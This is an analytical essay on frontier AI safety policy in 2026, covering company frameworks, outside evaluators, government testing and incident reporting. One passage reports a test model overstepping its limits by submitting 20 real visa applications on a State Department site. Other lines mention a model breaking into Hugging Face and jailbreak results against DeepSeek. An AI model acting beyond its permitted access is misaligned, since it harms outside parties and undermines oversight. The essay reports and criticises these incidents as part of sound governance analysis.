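Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, was partly meant to put pressure on the company, because staff who wanted to launch a model would have to finish the protections first. Anthropic says this worked, and that having to comply pushed it to build better filters against chemical and biological weapons. The policy left the requirements for later, more dangerous models largely undefined, and the company hoped governments would be ready to help by the time those models arrived.

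By February 2026 Anthropic had given up on that plan. The main reasons it gave were that its thresholds were ambiguous, American politics had moved towards competitiveness and growth, and some of the strongest protections looked impossible for one company to provide. It cited a RAND report, which found that security capable of stopping the most skilled state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

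Anthropic says it could have kept its old structure by writing easy requirements for the higher levels, but that this would have undermined the policy's purpose. The company deserves some credit for not doing so, because outsiders might not have noticed for years.

The point about state hackers is the most convincing of Anthropic's reasons, but it only justifies not promising security against them by a certain date. The old policy already required Anthropic to stop if protections were missing. Anthropic dropped that requirement because it thinks stopping while others continued would leave AI development to less careful companies, so whether the rewrite is justified depends on whether that is true.

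Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, defends staying in the race with an example from recruitment. When new employees tell other companies that they chose Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, those companies almost always become more interested in that practice. Amodei concedes that being in the lead gives Anthropic more of this influence but also speeds up the whole field. He calls a general pause "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

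Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that this strategy isn't worthwhile if Anthropic's own standard is "woefully inadequate", since rivals then copy both the speed and the poor standard. The recruitment example supports the claim that companies copy one another's practices, but it doesn't show that those practices are strong enough, or that companies would copy an expensive one such as holding back a finished model.

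In April 2026 Anthropic reported meeting two goals in the roadmap that replaced some of its old promises. It said it had launched its "moonshot" research projects and completed an internal report on how changes to its data retention could improve its safeguards. This was an easy start, because launching a project is much easier than producing a defence that works. Anthropic replaced the launch goal with more detailed goals for the projects themselves, which should make the next round of grades more informative.

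### A clearer line or a higher one?

Anthropic revised its threshold for novel weapons on 26 May 2026. To reach it, a model must now be able to replace a rare specialist, whereas the earlier version was about helping "moderately resourced expert-backed teams". *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, a record kept by the policy-tracking service ConductAtlas, reproduces Anthropic's explanation. The company calls the change a clarification of what it had always meant, and believes its reasons for placing earlier models below the old threshold also apply to the new one.

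On an ordinary reading, the new threshold is harder to reach. A good AI assistant might help an experienced building firm finish a bridge months sooner, but the firm would still need the one engineer who understands the riverbed. That much help could be enough under the first wording, but the second requires the assistant to replace the engineer.

The timing of the revision looks suspicious because Anthropic released Fable 5 two weeks later. Anthropic also placed Mythos 5 below the threshold, even though it thought the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers if it had no safeguards. That conclusion would probably have been harder to defend under the old wording.

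But the old wording made the verdict depend on how much help the assessors thought was enough, since almost any capable model gives an expert team some help. Replacing a specialist is a more definite standard. An edit can make a threshold both clearer and higher, and the word "clarification" describes only the first change.

Anthropic could have addressed the suspicion by judging the next few models under both the old and new wordings and publishing both results. Readers could then have seen which models, if any, passed only because the wording had changed.

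### When a rival has fewer protections

OpenAI and Google both allow themselves to consider what competitors have released. If OpenAI relaxes its protections because of a less careful rival, it has to announce this, and it doesn't appear to have made such an announcement yet. Google considers rival models as part of its ordinary judgement about residual risk, and apparently doesn't have to announce when they affect the result.

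Both rules assume that an attacker can get the same help elsewhere. That is true only if the rival's model is as good at the dangerous task, easy for the attacker to get and likely to stay unprotected. If the rival repairs its filters a month later, the company that relaxed its own may become the easiest place to get help. A sensible version of either rule would therefore make any relaxation expire unless the company showed that the rival's model was still as dangerous.

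Another problem arises when several companies follow the same rule. Suppose a careless developer's filters stop 20% of attackers, while two careful companies stop 95%. The first careful company drops to 80%, which is still far more protective than the careless one. The second can now cite two weaker rivals, and drops to 70%. If the careless developer then withdraws its model, the two careful companies still stop far fewer attackers than before, although each can say it behaved more responsibly than another company. OpenAI's condition that overall risk must not meaningfully rise should prevent this, but only if OpenAI considers how its rivals will respond as well as what they have already done.

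### Do the lines move when models get close?

Critics see a pattern in these changes, in which a company sets a strict rule while the danger is distant, then finds it unworkable when a valuable model is about to break it. Nolan reports that days before Anthropic's stock market debut in November, a coalition organised by the nonprofit Center for AI Safety declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. Several prominent safety researchers had broken with the company in the preceding months.

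The companies reply that they wrote their early rules before anyone had much experience of testing frontier models. That is true, and a poor threshold can do harm by diverting staff and attention from more useful work. But inexperience would lead to mistakes in both directions, so if companies were only correcting mistakes, they should fairly often find that a threshold was too lenient.

Google is one counterexample. Its April 2026 update added thresholds for less extreme harm and raised its security standard for dangerous models, with new measures against insiders and well-resourced criminals. The GovAI analysis describes the update as a meaningful improvement. OpenAI's handling of Astra is another counterexample. The Critical threshold was worded loosely enough for OpenAI to argue that Astra hadn't reached it, but the company applied the rating and accepted the delays, although it had also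 begun rewriting the framework.

The charge therefore fits Anthropic's changes in 2026 better than it fits the whole industry. Even so, the company has acted more cautiously than its rules require. In February it weakened its promise to pause, but it had paused by the end of November.

However, voluntary caution is hard for others to rely on. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a nonprofit that works on AI standards, made this complaint about the summer's slowdowns, telling Fortune (2026) that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" instead of one-off decisions. In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed coordinating a voluntary safety pause with rival companies, but Siddiqui notes that the companies may struggle to agree.

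Amodei proposes a law that would let the government block a model's release, or its training or use inside a company, when the risk to the public is unacceptable. Lifland disagrees with much of Amodei's essay but supports this power. Officials would have to make contested judgements with weak evidence, as companies do now, but Lifland thinks this is better than trusting companies to weigh the risks and benefits of their own work on the public's behalf.

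## Who outside the company checks?

Government institutes and specialist evaluators test many frontier models before release, usually at the developer's invitation. Neither British law nor American federal law makes a company hand over a new model for testing. The European Union comes closest to requiring it, and several American states make companies publish their safety plans and report serious incidents.

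### The conflict of interest

A developer that writes, runs and grades its own tests is judging a product it wants to sell. This can cause trouble even if nobody cheats, because a score depends on many defensible choices, such as which version of the model to test and how to count refusals. Suppose a company could mark a test in three reasonable ways, each with an independent 20% chance of putting a dangerous model below the danger threshold. If the company picks one method in advance, it will miss the danger 20% of the time, but if it tries all three and keeps the most favourable result, it will miss the danger 49% of the time.

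Companies sometimes score tests in ways that make a model look more dangerous rather than safer. OpenAI counted GPT-6 Astra's refusals as correct answers, for example, and said so. When a company doesn't explain such choices, people who see only the final score can't tell whether they made the model look more dangerous or less.

California's expert advisers recommend a "trust but verify" approach in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). Under this approach, companies design their own safety practices and someone else checks their claims. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) quotes the advisers' warning that "transparency alone is insufficient". The advisers' example was the tobacco industry, which misled the public even though evidence of harm was available.

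### Government testers

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is part of a government department and isn't a regulator. Companies give it access voluntarily, and it had tested more than 30 models by the end of 2025. It publishes some work in detail, including its cyber results and its report on the July 2026 incident. For many other tests, the public gets only a short summary in the developer's system card.

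Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in the Department of Commerce. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic have had agreements since 2024, and the government later renegotiated them, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

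CAISI gets good access in some respects. Developers often give it models with reduced or no safeguards, specialists from other agencies can join the tests, and the agreements allow work in classified settings. By May it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, but the public has seen detailed results for only a few.

CAISI has been more open about Chinese models. In September 2025, it published a comparison in which DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models. CAISI didn't need DeepSeek's permission, because anyone can download the model. It has a reason to be more tactful about companies that invite it to test their models, because it depends on those invitations and the companies could stop making them.

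Outside testers rarely get much time with a model before release. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), lets developers give the government access for "up to 30 days" before other trusted partners get the model. Thirty days is the maximum, so three days would also comply. OpenAI promised on 7 August that government agencies and selected safety organisations would test Astra. Even testers who started at once would have had less than four weeks before its release to plan and run their tests and report problems for OpenAI to fix.

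### Can a government stop a release?

Neither institute can block a model. The executive order also says that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises mandatory licensing or approval before release.

In June 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls. Mills (2026) reports in *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* that the department told Anthropic to get export licences for its Mythos and Fable models after researchers found ways past their safeguards. Mills calls this the first time the United States had applied export controls directly to a model's weights. Anthropic has confirmed that it received an export control directive, but it has not confirmed every detail of Mills's account.

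The government can hold back a model without a law on testing. This is fast, but it leaves companies with no published standard to meet and the public with no way to judge whether officials acted on good evidence.

The White House's testing framework has the same weakness. Officials finalised it in August but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Forlini (2026) reported that only a select group of companies would know the details. People briefed on the framework told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that it covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either term.

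The order tells officials to use a classified test of *cyber* ability to decide which models are covered, and the head of the National Security Agency makes the decision. If they follow the order literally, a model that is unremarkable at hacking but excellent at troubleshooting virus experiments could escape review. Officials may interpret "national security risks" more broadly, but outsiders can't check while the framework is secret.

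### Evaluators the company invites

SecureBio and Irregular both test OpenAI's models before release and publish reports under their own names, which is much better than a sentence in the company's system card. Irregular's report on Astra, for example, described less dramatic results than OpenAI's own trials did.

The full contracts don't appear to be public. OpenAI has said that it offers to pay outside assessors or cover their costs for using its models. It also said that some decline the money and that payment never depends on the results. METR says it takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, although it relies on them for access to their models.

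Control over publication can matter as much as money. When METR published its assessment of GPT-5 in August 2025, it disclosed that it had worked under a nondisclosure agreement and that OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the post. A company can reasonably check a report for trade secrets and dangerous details, but a right to approve the whole text also lets it object to an embarrassing conclusion. Readers also can't tell what an evaluator left out to avoid an argument.

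Pollution audits in India provide good evidence that it matters who hires the auditor. In the state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. Esther Duflo and colleagues reported in 2013 on an experiment in which about half the factories got randomly assigned auditors paid from a central fund. Other inspectors rechecked some of these auditors' readings. The assigned auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories they audited then polluted less.

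A second biologist would find it harder to recheck whether a model's help was "meaningful" than a second inspector would to remeasure a chimney's emissions. The choice of auditor therefore matters more in AI, because a lenient judgement is harder to expose.

American AI companies are about to hire their own auditors, as Gujarat's factories did. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, reports that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have each agreed to hire an external auditor, form an internal safety-monitoring team and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December 2026. Minimum internal standards for those controls should follow by the end of January, when each company also aims to have an independent board committee review its compliance.

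These promises are voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish, so an auditor hired on 31 December could be useful by the summer or could still be negotiating access. The promises add dates to an accord that President Trump and AI executives signed in September. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) described the accord as including independent audits.

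### What the law requires

A law can require a company to publish its safety plans, test its models, report incidents, or meet a fixed standard. Western governments have mostly chosen publication and reporting.

| | Publish a safety framework | Test models | Report incidents | Meet a fixed standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Code signatories publish a summary where necessary | Yes, for models with "systemic risk" | Yes; the Code's deadlines run from 2 to 15 days | No score; the company must justify accepting the risk |
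| California | Yes, for large developers | Only as the company's own framework provides | Within 15 days, or 24 hours for an imminent threat | No |
| New York, due to take effect in January 2027 | Yes, for large developers | Only as the company's own framework provides | Within 72 hours | No |
| US federal government | No | Voluntary | The White House demands it, without a new law | No |

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, including by adversarial testing, and to reduce the risks they find. Companies that sign the Code of Practice must also bring in independent evaluators, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company can't find anyone qualified. The second exception could cover many models if good evaluators stay scarce.

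Meta refused to sign the Code, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. The Act still binds both companies, but they have to find another way to show that they comply.

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework is its public summary under the Code. The company says it won't release a model whose remaining risk is above an acceptable level, and that it records why it accepted the risk and what could make that reasoning fail. But OpenAI chooses the acceptable level, so the European rules do more to make the company explain its judgement than to replace it.

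The European Commission has stronger powers than either testing institute. It can evaluate a model itself, appoint independent experts to do so, and order a company to restrict or withdraw the model. Its power to fine developers of general-purpose models was due to begin in August 2026. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has applied since January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and puts heavier duties on companies with annual revenue above $500 million, according to the Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow*. Large developers must disclose their risk assessments and how much outside evaluators were involved, though a company that used none can comply by saying so.

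Companies also have to follow the frameworks they publish, so a voluntary promise can become enforceable. This gives them a reason to promise less. A firm risks a penalty if it pledges an outside laboratory trial for every model and then skips one, but it risks very little by pledging to "consider relevant evidence."

The maximum penalty in California is $1 million per violation, which a company with $30 billion in yearly revenue earns in about 18 minutes. A European fine of 3% of revenue would cost the same company $900 million. Bad publicity and shareholder lawsuits may worry a Californian company more than the penalty does.

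California's law could also fall behind the technology. An earlier draft of SB 53 would have let the attorney general update the law's definitions. The final version instead has a state department recommend changes to the legislature, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. In November 2026, Singer, Bateman and colleagues' *Trust but Verify* still described California as beginning to implement the law. The state had yet to settle questions such as how detailed the frameworks should be and how to sort incident reports.

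**New York and Illinois.** New York's RAISE Act resembles California's law but gives companies only 72 hours to report a serious incident. It creates an oversight office in the state's financial regulator. Illinois has passed a law on transparency, frameworks and incident reports, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

Since 2023, China has required companies to submit a security assessment and register with the authorities before launching many public generative AI services. A 2024 technical document sets fixed standards, which Western laws lack. At least 90% of a model's answers to a sample of 1,000 or more questions must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of the questions on a list of forbidden topics, and no more than 5% of those on a list it ought to answer. These tests mainly cover political content, discrimination and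 other unlawful material, so a model could pass them and still give a novice useful help with a weapon.

### Incidents that nobody has to report

Testing before release misses some dangers, so governments also want reports of what goes wrong afterwards. In California, the Office of Emergency Services receives these reports, according to Brookings. But the state defines a critical incident narrowly. The definition mostly covers death, injury and catastrophic risks that materialise, along with some cases in which a model deceives its developer.

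*The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a 2026 Anthropic incident in which a model under test was supposed to complete a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications across May and August. California's duty to report probably wouldn't apply, because nobody processed the applications and nobody was hurt, but the incident revealed the same failure of containment as the far more serious break-in at Hugging Face.

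Anthropic itself reported the applications to the government. The applications prompted the first "action" by President Trump's new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, according to *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026). The task force told developers to disclose incidents immediately and warned that it would not tolerate delay.

Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that the group discussed no new laws or regulations at its first formal meeting in October, although one of its leaders is building a system for companies to send early warnings. Federal agencies also published voluntary advice on preparing for incidents during training. Relying on voluntary cooperation may work while companies want the administration's goodwill, but a small developer that expects nothing from Washington has less reason to report an embarrassing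 mistake.

### How the companies compare

In 2025, Jennifer Wang and colleagues used public evidence to score 16 companies on the voluntary commitments they had made to the White House. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was just over 50%. The average for protecting model weights was only 17%. A company with excellent security would do badly if it never described that security publicly.

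The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, asked eight experts to grade eight developers for its winter 2025 index. The experts used 35 indicators in areas such as risk assessment and information sharing. Anthropic and OpenAI got C+, Google DeepMind got C, xAI, Z.ai, Meta and DeepSeek got D, and Alibaba got D−. The grades reflect both what companies disclose and the experts' views of what a responsible company should do. The institute wants much tighter limits on AI than most companies do.

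The two rankings use different methods, but both show large gaps between the leaders and the rest. They are weaker evidence about which company is safest. A company that publishes a 200-page system card earns credit for openness but also gives critics more material in which to find problems, while a company that publishes a two-page card avoids most of that scrutiny.

Both comparisons are a year old, and several of the companies have since rewritten their policies. METR's comparison of safety frameworks also covers only what companies have promised to do. Checking whether they keep those promises would take an auditor with access to internal records, which is one reason the auditors due by the end of December could matter.

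### Models that nobody can recall

Outside checking before release is much more important for open-weight models, because the developer can't take back the copies people already have if testers later find a serious danger. Even the European Commission's power to order a withdrawal would do little about files on thousands of private computers. Outside checking is easier after release, since anyone can test the published files without asking the developer, as CAISI did with DeepSeek.

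The White House framework excludes open models and doesn't restrict them once released, according to Axios. A warning before release is most useful for these models, but including them would be difficult because many of the strongest come from Chinese developers that have no reason to give an American security agency early access.

Laws based on computing power can also fail to cover these models. A common rule of thumb for estimating training operations is to multiply the number of parameters a model uses for each token by the number of tokens in its training data, then by six. DeepSeek's V3, among the best open models when it was released in December 2024, used 37 billion parameters per token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Its training therefore took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a thirtieth of California's threshold and a third of the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk.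 As training gets more efficient, a developer could build a dangerously capable model without reaching either threshold.

### Should independent testing be mandatory?

The events of 2026 have strengthened the case for independent testing. Outside testers might also have underestimated the model that broke into Hugging Face, but they would have had no product to protect and might have questioned assumptions that OpenAI's staff shared. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that the country shouldn't accept the products of powerful AI on faith in the institutions that make it.

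Some developers now ask for more outside testing. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* urges governments to strengthen the public bodies that evaluate models before release and to support independent assessment. This is welcome, though OpenAI also has something to gain. A rule that costs every developer $10 million per model would hardly affect OpenAI but could keep a small competitor out of the market.

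Congress has three serious proposals to consider, which *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compared in early December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, let the government block dangerous models, and leave stronger state laws in place.

- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside companies to test models before staff or the public use them. Models would have to meet standards set by the government.
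- The MONITOR Act would require a licence before release and rely on independent organisations to verify safety. Hashim and colleagues say this would in effect formalise what the administration already does.
- The FRONTIER Act would also use independent verifiers but would set no binding federal safety standards.

Only the SAFE AI Act has support from both parties, and so far that means one Republican.

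Opponents doubt that lawmakers can write good tests for a technology that changes every few months. For this reason, the American Enterprise Institute considers mandatory transparency the right starting point. Vinh Nguyen, former chief AI officer of the National Security Agency, argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success* (2026) that self-regulation can be effective if companies work closely with the government and others.

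The pace of change is a strong reason not to write particular tests into law. The law could still require an independent tester to choose and run the tests, since that tester can change them as quickly as the company can.

Companies don't want competitors to learn how their models work, and nobody wants a public list of biology questions that a dangerous model answers well. An outside evaluator can keep both secret and still publish its verdict, how long it had to test, which versions it tested and any limits on its access. Classified testing is harder to reconcile with public accountability. At a minimum, a legislative committee could see the classified results.

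**Expertise.** Few people know enough about both AI and weapons to test a frontier model, and companies pay them well. The credits of *Trust but Verify* give an idea of how small this field is. Since working on the report, one of its writers has joined Anthropic, another has joined the California office that receives incident reports, and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI. Singer and colleagues say California needs to strengthen its supply of evaluators. The Atlantic Council's *AI is sprinting past human control. Can testing and evaluation catch up?* (2026) says frontier models are exposing the limits of American testing more generally.

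A testing law passed before there are enough testers could produce quick, superficial approvals that companies then use as advertising. The shortage is a reason to start with the few most capable models and to pay public evaluators competitively. Waiting for more testers first probably wouldn't work, because few people will train for the job until someone is required to hire them.

An early draft of the June executive order proposed 90 days of mandatory testing, according to The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order*. The signed version makes testing voluntary and shortens it to 30 days. A long wait has drawbacks. AISI found that closed models were four to seven months ahead of open models on cyber tasks, and defenders would lose 43% to 75% of that lead if they couldn't use a new closed model during a 90-day review.

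Most of this drawback disappears if selected defenders get the model while the review continues, which the executive order already allows. A regulator could also set a firm deadline, after which the company may release the model unless officials publish a reason to stop it. Officials would have to produce evidence and couldn't block a model just by being slow.

**Security.** Each outside organisation that holds a copy of a model is another place someone could steal it from, and evaluators often need the version with the fewest safeguards. AISI's incident in July showed that even a careful public body can lose control of a test. OpenAI has said it will recommend security controls to outside partners who run riskier tests, and the White House framework calls for secure storage and detailed logs of who uses each model.

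The SAFE AI Act would place evaluators inside the company, so the model would not have to be sent anywhere. But inspectors who work alongside the staff for years may come to share their views. Rotating inspectors regularly would help, as would barring them from taking a job at the company soon afterwards. Even if Congress passed the draft as written, most of its measures would start only after 18 months, though the Commerce Secretary could order emergency halts almost immediately.
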